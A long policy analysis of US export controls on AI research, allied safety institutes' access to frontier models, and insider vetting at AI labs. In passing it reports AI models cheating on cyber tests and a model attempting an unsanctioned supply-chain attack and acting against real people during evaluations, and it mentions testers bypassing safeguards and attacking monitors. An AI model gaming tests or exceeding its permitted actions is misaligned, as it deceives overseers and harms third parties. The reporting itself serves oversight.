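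BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. BIS counts work intended for publication even if no journal accepts it. The exclusion from the EAR covers only the results, so controlled technology supplied for the research stays controlled. The results also become subject to the EAR if the researchers or their employer decide to keep them private.

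The conditions can also affect who joins the project. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* says that the lab's scientists lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the citizenship of the research team. A lab that admits only Americans to a project to avoid export problems may therefore make its results harder to share.

The ITAR have a similar exclusion for information in the "public domain", but it is narrower because it depends on particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research that is ordinarily published. According to Just Security, information that counts as published under the EAR may still fail the ITAR test. Researchers who misjudge the rules can go to prison. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of exporting technical data from an Air Force drone project, in part by letting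 a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with it.

### Four pieces of research

Suppose a researcher at an American lab writes an interpretability paper, which explains how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. Its subject probably matches no entry on the control list, so she could show the draft to most foreign colleagues even without an exclusion. If she is free to publish, the draft is outside the EAR. This remains true if her employer checks it for proprietary information that the company supplied. But if the employer can block any paper that would help a competitor, she is not free to publish, and the exclusion applies only after the employer clears the paper. She can then send it to anyone under the EAR.

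Suppose she finds an unpublished way past a model's safeguards, and her proof is a transcript containing the model's instructions for making a nerve agent. She wants to keep the method private and tell only the developer and AISI, so neither exclusion covers it. The method may be only a few paragraphs of text, which are probably EAR99 and can go to London without a licence. The transcript may be controlled technology or technical data. She should send the method first and leave out the model's answer until someone has determined its export classification.

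BIS could still tell the researcher that she needs a licence if it saw a risk of a prohibited use, and CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All* notes that BIS can do so orally or in writing. A harder problem is that the exclusions favour less careful researchers. If she posted her method online, it would be excluded as published, even though criminals could read it. The Diffusion Rule had the same effect on model weights.

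In a joint test report, AISI and CAISI could publish their methods and scores and keep the dangerous answers in a confidential annex. Scientists at an American federal agency can put their work through the agency's own review without losing the fundamental-research exclusion. BIS's regulation has no matching provision for a foreign government's review, so Britain's AISI should avoid promising anyone a general veto over the findings. The exclusion would not cover the annex, even though both institutes belong to governments. CAISI might be able to send the annex to AISI under the EAR's easier terms for Britain, but if it contained ITAR technical data, CAISI would need State Department approval or one of the special permissions for American agencies. If AISI wrote the annex, British export law would apply to the copy it sent to Washington.

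In the last case, a university team studies unreleased weights under a confidentiality agreement. The weights are an input to the research, so the exclusion never covers them. At present this rarely matters for an ally, but it would if BIS listed weights again. The exclusion can cover the team's findings, depending on the agreement. It still applies if the company reviews the paper solely to make sure that it doesn't reveal the weights or other secrets the company provided. If the company also has the right to suppress embarrassing results, the findings are subject to the EAR until that restriction ends.

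BIS's regulation gives this right of review to a "sponsor" of the research, and it isn't clear whether a company that lends weights but provides no funding qualifies. The team would benefit from settling this before it starts work, because a company whose new model has failed a safety test may want to delay the paper.

### Code, weights and free speech

Any American control on research or code must also satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Export licences raised this question in the 1990s, when the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) recount his complaint that he was not free to teach the algorithm or discuss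 it at conferences.

A district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that his source code was speech, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. It did not extend this to object code, which only computers read. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on whether source code is speech.

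In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a second appeals court also held that source code is protected, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful. In 1996, a judge in Washington had rejected a similar challenge from Philip Karn, whom the government allowed to export encryption code in a printed book but not the same code on a disk. Under BIS rules, a printed book of encryption source code is still not subject to the EAR, while the electronic version can be.

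None of these cases involved model weights, and the Supreme Court decided none of them. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. An essay on the legal site Lawfare also argues that weights are unprotected, because they work only as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models have a claim to full protection because they are models of human expression. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the middle position that weights and outputs are tools for expression and get weaker protection than speech itself.

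The middle view is the most convincing. Weights contain no particular message, though people use them to produce many, whereas a film file contains something its makers chose to express. A person can't read any idea in a file of weights, but that can't be decisive, because a film file is also unreadable without a machine.

A licensing system for model weights doesn't have to wait for courts to decide whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any such system should include free-speech protections either way. This is prudent because a court that later found weights to be speech might otherwise strike down the whole system. A well-known model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt court review, and put the burden of proof on the censor.

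The June letter to Anthropic offered much less than this, since it didn't even explain the danger. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), published in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the order a prior restraint or a licensing system. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary court review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Congress would probably have to change that exemption to give licence applicants prompt review.

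Legal scholars also disagree about how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that Americans have a constitutional right to receive them. Salib, a law professor, argues that they are not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating. He would still give them lesser protection, as courts do when a law burdens listening or a tool for speaking, such as a loudspeaker.

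Safety research has a stronger claim to free-speech protection than weights or a model's answers, because a paper is a person explaining something to others. Mark and Scher regard a government scheme for classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think academic work is clearly protected and commercial research perhaps less so. A rule requiring a licence to send a grading guide privately to a foreign colleague would be easier to defend, because the author could still publish her general findings.

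### Findings lost and findings leaked

Strict controls can keep testers from working with the foreign experts they need. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a first licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes labs to finish their tests within weeks. A lab that won't wait may leave out foreign experts or shorten the test. Bloomfield and colleagues also cite a paper in *Science*, by researchers working in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that exposed weaknesses AI could exploit to defeat the safety screening of DNA orders, and helped to fix them. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in lighter regulation, but the request concerned safety tests rather than sales.

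Weak control is also risky, because a good test set can serve as a guide to misuse. Test writers break a dangerous project into steps, identify what goes wrong at each one and write down the solution. Someone could study the test set or train a model on it. Mark and Scher illustrate how much a single finding can matter with an example from 1940, when physicists in America withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

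Those physicists voluntarily kept their result secret from everyone. Export licensing protects a grading guide only from foreign persons, so limiting copies and vetting every reader would protect most of these guides better than checking nationality. Export law does give developers a useful incentive to find out how their models answer, because they might be liable for those answers.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that approved organisations should be able to share test material with specialists from low-risk countries without individual licences. In return, the organisations would screen staff, keep records and accept audits. This would suit AISI and the large labs, whose most sensitive guides are the ones that now need a licence. It would do less for independent researchers who find a bypass but belong to no approved organisation. Unless BIS and the State Department also give them a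 lawful way to send the full evidence to the people who can fix the bypass, they may report only part of it.

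## How allied testing institutes get access to American models

A foreign institute cannot test an unreleased American model until the developer gives it access. How much the institute learns depends on the kind of access it gets, and testers of a closed model could have roughly five kinds.

### Five levels of access

| Level of access | What a tester can find out |
|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer can get from the model, and how hard its safeguards are to get past |
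| Interface with safeguards off | What the model can do when nothing blocks it |
| Fine-tuning | Whether further training removes refusals, or brings out abilities that questions alone don't reveal |
| Internal reasoning | How the model reached an answer, and whether it noticed that it was in a test |
| Weights | What happens inside the model as it works, and anything on the rows above, without the company watching |

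A tester who has only the public interface must wait for a model's release. When the model refuses a request, she also can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the answer. Turning off the safeguards addresses this second problem, but developers can do so to different degrees. A developer may, for example, switch off its classifiers, the separate filters that screen questions and answers, but leave in place the refusals that the model learned in training.

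Testers can fine-tune a model to see how long its safeguards would last against someone determined to remove them. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked well but might not survive further training. Testers could not have learned this just by querying the finished models.

AISI said in July that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. Testers have a better chance of telling deliberate cheating from a misunderstanding if they can read the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, though this is not always a true account of why the model did something.

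AISI has certainly had the first two levels of access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's flagship model before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off. The institute has also attacked the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems, which an ordinary customer could not do. Its summaries of its published work don't mention fine-tuning a closed American model, reading its full reasoning or holding its weights, though it may have done any of these. In January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan refused to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute had received, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

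### Agreements, none of them a licence

AISI gets access through voluntary agreements with developers. Its published list includes a December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a May 2026 partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The British government also signed an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025, which covered economic opportunities as well as responsible development. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* attributes that agreement to the government's Sovereign AI unit.

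In April 2024, AISI and its American counterpart also made a government-to-government agreement to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. Later that year, they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before their release.

None of these arrangements is an export licence, so CAISI's promise to share models would not have helped AISI if the law had required one. The law usually doesn't require a licence, but a voluntary agreement doesn't oblige a company to provide its next model, so AISI can lose access without anyone breaking the law.

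### From April to the June order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. AISI was among the first testers outside the United States. It found that the model had improved on self-contained hacking puzzles and improved significantly on multi-step simulated attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI concluded the model could exploit weakly protected systems and advised defenders to install updates, control access and keep thorough logs.

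Early in June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. The Australia Today's *Australian organisations get access to Anthropic's restricted AI model* cites a Financial Times report that the expansion gave access to organisations across the Five Eyes countries, to NATO and to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. For ENISA, the expansion only began a negotiation.

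AISI also tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including Fable 5's safeguards, before their launch in June. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that only a handful of organisations had received this early access, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same debate, a peer claimed that the institute had found ways round the safeguards, some of which could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed only that AISI had tested the models. If the peer was right, the institute could only report its findings. The peer wanted Parliament to give it the power to delay a launch.

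By then the June order had cut off access. Many allied governments had spent months arranging access to Mythos for their departments, banks and companies, according to The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models*, and the order applied to all of them.

### September: Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for approved American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a committee of MPs that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month.

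British officials were less calm in private. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* quotes a government source who feared that AISI would stop getting the most advanced models. Some in Whitehall suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold this one, but had no confirmation. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to bring in more partners, in the US and abroad, as soon as possible.

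ENISA did slightly better. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Anthropic had proposed giving ENISA access in late May, and the two sides then argued for months over what kind and how much. The June order interrupted the talks. By the time ENISA got access, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not receive.

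Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links the request to models the companies had launched two days earlier, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

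An American official told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't necessarily contradict him, since a rule that Americans test first would still let the British test afterwards. Mythos 5.1 differs because Anthropic had kept it from every foreign organisation even after launch.

### October to December

The policy changed again within three weeks of the report. On 12 October, Narayan, by then AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a reversal by Washington. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites The Telegraph's report that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic,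 OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking.

He did not list every model, and The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is therefore unclear from his announcement whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. OpenAI, at least, was sharing models before launch again. RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Astra прошла самый сложный кибертест британского правительства* reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released that model in mid-November.

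### The case for American review first

The official explained the September request by saying that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a serious argument, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software can presumably find them in American government systems, and officials would like to repair those flaws before anyone else looks for them.

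AISI had also given Washington some reason for caution, although the official is not reported to have mentioned it. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It later examined why the model involved, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute stopped its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring, and resumed most of its work by 1 October. American companies had similar accidents that summer, so the incident is a stronger reason to test carefully than to leave testing to Americans.

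Withholding a login also protects less than it seems to, because a tester with a login has no copy of the weights to lose. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies lacked the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, the more serious leak would come from the companies.

Testing second leaves AISI less time before a model's launch. If American testers used all 30 days envisaged in the June executive order and the company then launched on schedule, AISI would start testing on the day the model launched to the public. Testing in parallel would avoid this delay, but American agencies would lose their head start on repairs.

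### What a second tester found

The British government replied that "these risks do not stop at national borders" and that no country can tackle them alone. As stated, this barely supports giving AISI any particular model. The institute made a stronger case on 1 December, when it published the results of a test called Zero Energy.

Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months preparing it with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), nobody had planted a way in. The model started with a computer on the network but no valid login for the company's systems. It had to recover the scrambled password for the research department's main administrator account.

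GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took just over five hours. AISI said that the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier simulated networks. AISI had expected the test to last for months, but The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that a model solved the test "the first time we used it".

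The conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' protections was off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models skip part of the intended route. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can break into any well-protected organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. He told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

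AISI needed access to the newest models for this, through an interface with the safeguards disabled, but it did not need the weights. If OpenAI had given it nothing later than GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute would have recorded repeated failures, and the NCSC would have had much less reason to tell British companies to review their defences. American testers could no doubt have built something similar, but AISI was the one that did, and the NCSC, which had helped it, could turn the result into advice the same day.

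### What allied governments want

Other allies worry more about depending on a supplier that can cut them off than about the order of testing. President Macron's warning in June about an American off switch concerned whole economies, not just testers. The European Commission said at the time that security was a shared concern and that the American measures should not discriminate against partners.

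After the November elections, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, told the Australian journalist James Massola that Australia should get priority access to the most capable American models. She also said the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes countries. According to the summary in HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, her reason is that the United States relies on those partners and so has to collaborate with them. She also wants a unified set of Western AI tools.

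Her proposal would suit AISI and the new Australian institute. It would not help ENISA or testers in Paris or Tokyo, and intelligence-sharing is a strange basis for deciding who tests a commercial model. It is attractive because the Five Eyes governments already trust one another with secrets at least as dangerous as access to a model.

Some Australians would prefer a written promise of access. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* predicted in April that governments might have to negotiate access, and cautioned that even this could not be taken for granted. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends formal commitments from Washington, starting with a technology agreement the two countries are already negotiating. It also advises Australia to build up things Americans need, such as critical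 minerals and testing skills, though it concedes that none of these gives Australia enough leverage yet.

The Economist cites a discouraging precedent. Britain shared its early nuclear research with the United States during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with all countries, including allies. Cooperation fully resumed only after Britain had shown that it could build its own bomb. Britain has no frontier AI developer to give it similar leverage, so the best AISI can offer in return for access is probably the quality of its tests.

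### Orders and requests

The only publicly known case of export law keeping an American model from AISI in 2026 is the June order, which lasted eighteen days. The year's other changes in access had other causes. Anthropic chose to share Mythos Preview in April. In September it kept Mythos 5.1 in the United States, although its licence requirement for Mythos 5 had ended two months earlier and there was no public sign of a new one. Butcher writes that the White House then "ordered" companies to stop sharing, but the earlier reports, including Mint's, describe a request, and none of them cites a legal power. The restriction apparently ended because of lobbying.

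The law still matters when the White House only makes a request, because developers have known since June that a letter could follow. Anthropic has not explained why it held back Mythos 5.1, so it is unknown whether this was the reason.

For an allied institute, a request is in some ways worse than an order. The June letter cited two provisions, which a customer could challenge in court. When the request goes to a company, AISI has no text to read, no deadline and nothing to appeal against. A request is easier to withdraw than an order, as the British found in October, but Narayan was cautious about what he had won. He said that with someone else's technology, one has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

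Nor is the informal route reliably quick. ENISA waited more than three months for Mythos 5, longer than BIS's average for a licence application.

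## Vetting and access control inside AI companies

An AI company has to decide which staff may access which materials, even if no allied institute requests access. The June order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day. Companies in other industries that employ foreign persons set out their access rules in a technology control plan, which a company can write even if it isn't applying for a licence.

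Most weights are probably EAR99, so an AI company may need no licence for most of its foreign staff. It must still prevent some of them from seeing the few items that do need a licence, such as a grading guide for a nerve-agent test, and it must notice when a model produces similar material.

### The six elements of a plan

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which predate 2013, list what the agency looks for: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The FAQs give only these headings, so each company has to work out what they mean for its own business.

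Management has to be committed to compliance because the rest of the plan slows the company down. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Compliance Guidelines* say that compliance "flows from the top down", starting with a written statement. In an AI company, such a statement means little unless a compliance officer can delay a test to work out what the model's answers contain. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that some staff complained to OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. One of the newspaper's sources said that in August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, which is better evidence of commitment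 than a signed statement.

Physical security matters to export law because a foreign person can receive technology by looking at a screen or overhearing a conversation. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers keep out most of a company's staff, whatever their nationality.

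Information security determines which files and systems each person can open. According to the Indian Express report, anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. If one of those projects contained listed technology, every foreign engineer who read that code might have received an export. A company can avoid this by keeping such projects in separate repositories and naming a person to approve each reader.

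Staff training at AI companies seems to focus on spies. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario that OpenAI gave its employees, in which a friendly parent at a playground turns out to be a foreign agent. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. Export-control training has to cover ordinary mistakes, such as pasting a model's answer into a chat channel that includes a colleague on a visa.

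The company evaluates itself by checking whether people follow the plan. It might check whether each of fifty people who opened a restricted guide last month had permission and a valid visa. Former project members can still have access even when the written plan looks complete.

### Logging what the model says

Most companies' access logs record who opened which file. Just Security argues that this is not enough for an AI company, because an internal model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. It proposes that labs log what employees type into their models and what the models answer.

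If an engineer on a work visa asks an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, how to stabilise a toxin, a file log would show at most that he used the model. A log of inputs and outputs would show whether he received listed technology, which the company would need to know before deciding whether to report a violation to BIS. According to Just Security, logging should also deter misuse and help the company detect it.

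The OpenAI bugging case suggests that such logs can also be useful against spies. In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of planting a recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing reported by the Indian Express, he had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Investigators may have learned of these searches from the tool's records.

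The log contains every controlled answer the model has given, so a foreign engineer who maintains the logging system could receive an export by reading it. The company therefore has to restrict the log at least as tightly as the tests. It also needs software to pick out answers for review, since staff may send a model thousands of questions a day.

### Vetting by what a person can do

Just Security recommends matching the depth of a check to the harm someone's access could cause, as the US government does for its own jobs. For the most sensitive roles, it suggests adapting SEAD-4, the criteria US officials use to decide on security clearances, which include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability.

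| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, without sensitive access | Immigration status and government blacklists |
| Query unreleased models, or run chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tests | A deeper review of contacts with certain countries, like the one in section 126.18 of the ITAR |
| Move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from SEAD-4, and continuing checks after hiring |

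It makes sense to treat people who can disable safeguards like people who can copy the weights. With a few changes to a public model's filters, such a person could give an outside accomplice much of what the safeguards are meant to block, without taking any files.

Even a simple employment check can reveal a licence requirement that a nationality check would miss. In one of BIS's FAQs, a company wants to hire an Indian engineer who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, a government blacklist. The company needs a licence only if it will show him listed technology that requires one for India. If he is on sabbatical and still employed by the organisation, BIS treats sharing technology with him as sharing it with his employer, so the company needs a licence even for technology that could otherwise go to India without one. An AI company that hosts a professor on leave from a blacklisted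 Chinese university could likewise need a licence to share EAR99 material with them.

The middle tier may be much larger than Just Security expects. It assumes that most employees need only the basic check, but engineers at an AI company may use the newest internal model for ordinary programming. Reviewing all their contacts would be slow and intrusive. A company could keep the tier small by giving most staff a version with the safeguards on and reserving the unrestricted one for testers.

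### Security standards for AI laboratories

Published security standards for AI laboratories mainly address theft, so they start from the attacker's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, sets out five security levels. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force has since written a standard for the highest level. According to Just Security, it proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls, much like a good control plan.

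Security standards also rely on limits that work even if vetting fails. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to weights and limited how fast data could leave its systems. A dishonest employee would then need an accomplice to steal the weights, and the theft might take several days. Anthropic treated sophisticated insiders as outside the scope of its standard and did not claim that these measures would stop them.

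Meeting a security standard does not guarantee compliance with export law. A company that let two carefully vetted employees open a file of listed technology in a locked room, with every action logged, would still break the law if one of them was a Chinese citizen and the company had no licence to give them access. A company with only American staff could comply fully with the deemed-export rule and still have no protection against theft by an American.

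### How many people this affects

Just Security cites the July 2023 estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a think tank. According to the tracker, 38 percent of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

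Just Security reports that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. This seems high, given how many leading researchers work in China. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) gives the same percentage for elite AI researchers whose first degree came from outside the United States, which is a different group, so the figure warrants some caution.

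None of these figures counts citizenship, which is what matters under export law. The difference can be large, as in the defence industry. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) cites an estimate that half of the industry's science and engineering staff with advanced degrees are foreign-born, compared with 34 percent of such workers elsewhere. Defence companies work under the ITAR, so many of these people have presumably become citizens or permanent residents. AI companies have more reason to worry about recent arrivals, especially those facing long waits for a green card.

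### What employers may not do

The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers from rejecting or dismissing citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. None of them is a foreign person, so neither the EAR nor the ITAR gives a company a reason to reject them.

Companies have nevertheless cited export rules as a reason for treating some non-citizen workers differently. In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport for its export-compliance check. That August, the department sued SpaceX for refusing to consider refugees and people with asylum for jobs. SpaceX had said that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. A federal judge halted the case, and the department dropped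 it in February 2025, so no court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law.

An engineer on a temporary work visa lacks this protection, but other federal law forbids national-origin discrimination in hiring and assignments. A company may deny a Chinese citizen access to technology that it has no licence to share with him. It would have much more trouble justifying a rule that kept Chinese-born Americans off the same project, because giving them access would not be an export.

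BIS's FAQs address an employer's concern that anti-discrimination rules forbid asking for the personal details a licence application requires. BIS answers that this information normally comes from a résumé or background check. The safest approach is probably to ask every successful candidate for a restricted role the same questions about immigration status, and to keep those questions separate from the check on permission to work, unlike General Motors, which had combined them.

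California, where most of the leading labs have their headquarters, adds another obstacle. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer that commissions a third-party background report on someone to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence. His reason, quoted in Just Security, was that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

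Lyons is right that a spy could learn from the report what investigators had noticed. An honest applicant could also use it to show that investigators had confused him with someone of the same name, a real danger when many people share a few surnames. Just Security suggests that Congress override California's procedures for a defined set of sensitive jobs. If Congress did so, it should give applicants another way to correct mistakes.

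### What the government has offered

The federal government could do some of this vetting itself. In June 2026, a week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence and joint security exercises.

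Just Security suggests that agencies could withhold the sensitive evidence and give a company only a recommendation on whether to grant someone access. This would help a company that cannot investigate an applicant's contacts in Beijing, though neither the company nor the applicant could check the reasoning. A company that rejected someone on the basis of a secret recommendation might also struggle to defend the decision in court.

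The deadline passed in early October 2026. By early December, no one had publicly reported that the vetting help had begun, though an agency might well keep such work quiet. The memorandum makes the help optional and subject to funding, and gives companies no right to demand it.

AI companies have meanwhile done more themselves. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to try. Such applicants may also lie about their citizenship, so companies need reliable identity checks to enforce a nationality rule.

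### Whether to exclude some nationals

Just Security cites a report by The Information that administration officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but industry opposition kept the idea out of the June executive order. The argument for exclusion is that vetting can fail. Anthropic warned in a filing that state-backed actors could put pressure on employees after they join. An engineer with parents in China could pass every check and be threatened months later, but he couldn't hand over weights he had no access to.

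Two U.S. prosecutions provide some evidence for this view. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes charges that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* reports that a grand jury indicted three engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. Prosecutors say that confidential data went to Iran.

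These cases show that employees steal technology to benefit foreign states or companies, but they don't show how often. Prosecutions include only the people investigators caught, and nobody publishes how many foreign nationals at AI companies have stolen nothing. A security consultant told Mint that for every person caught there are "half a dozen" others, but he gave no data and sells security assessments. None of these cases is known to have involved the weights of a frontier model.

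Ding's case also supports measures less drastic than exclusion, such as forbidding undisclosed second jobs and investigating large file transfers, regardless of the employee's nationality. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew a similar lesson from the Alfozan case and called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

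Kraus, who also opposes exclusion, accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets, but argues that talented people will work somewhere and that it is better for American interests if they work in America. He adds that China has less to gain from copying because it is already close behind. This argument is weaker for hacking, where even a short lead can matter. The National Academies note that researchers from different countries inevitably learn from one another when they work together, and regard this as a strength of the American system.

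Just Security accepts that the ITAR policy against licences for Chinese nationals may require companies to exclude these employees from tests designed to draw weapons information from a model. This narrow exclusion would affect few jobs, and companies could still employ the same people on almost everything else.

People who argue for going further now often rely on the case of Alfozan, a Saudi citizen. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, has warned about foreign nationals at AI companies and pointed out that a spy can learn a lot without stealing a model. The allegations against Alfozan fit her second point well. His lawyer calls them out of character and notes that prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

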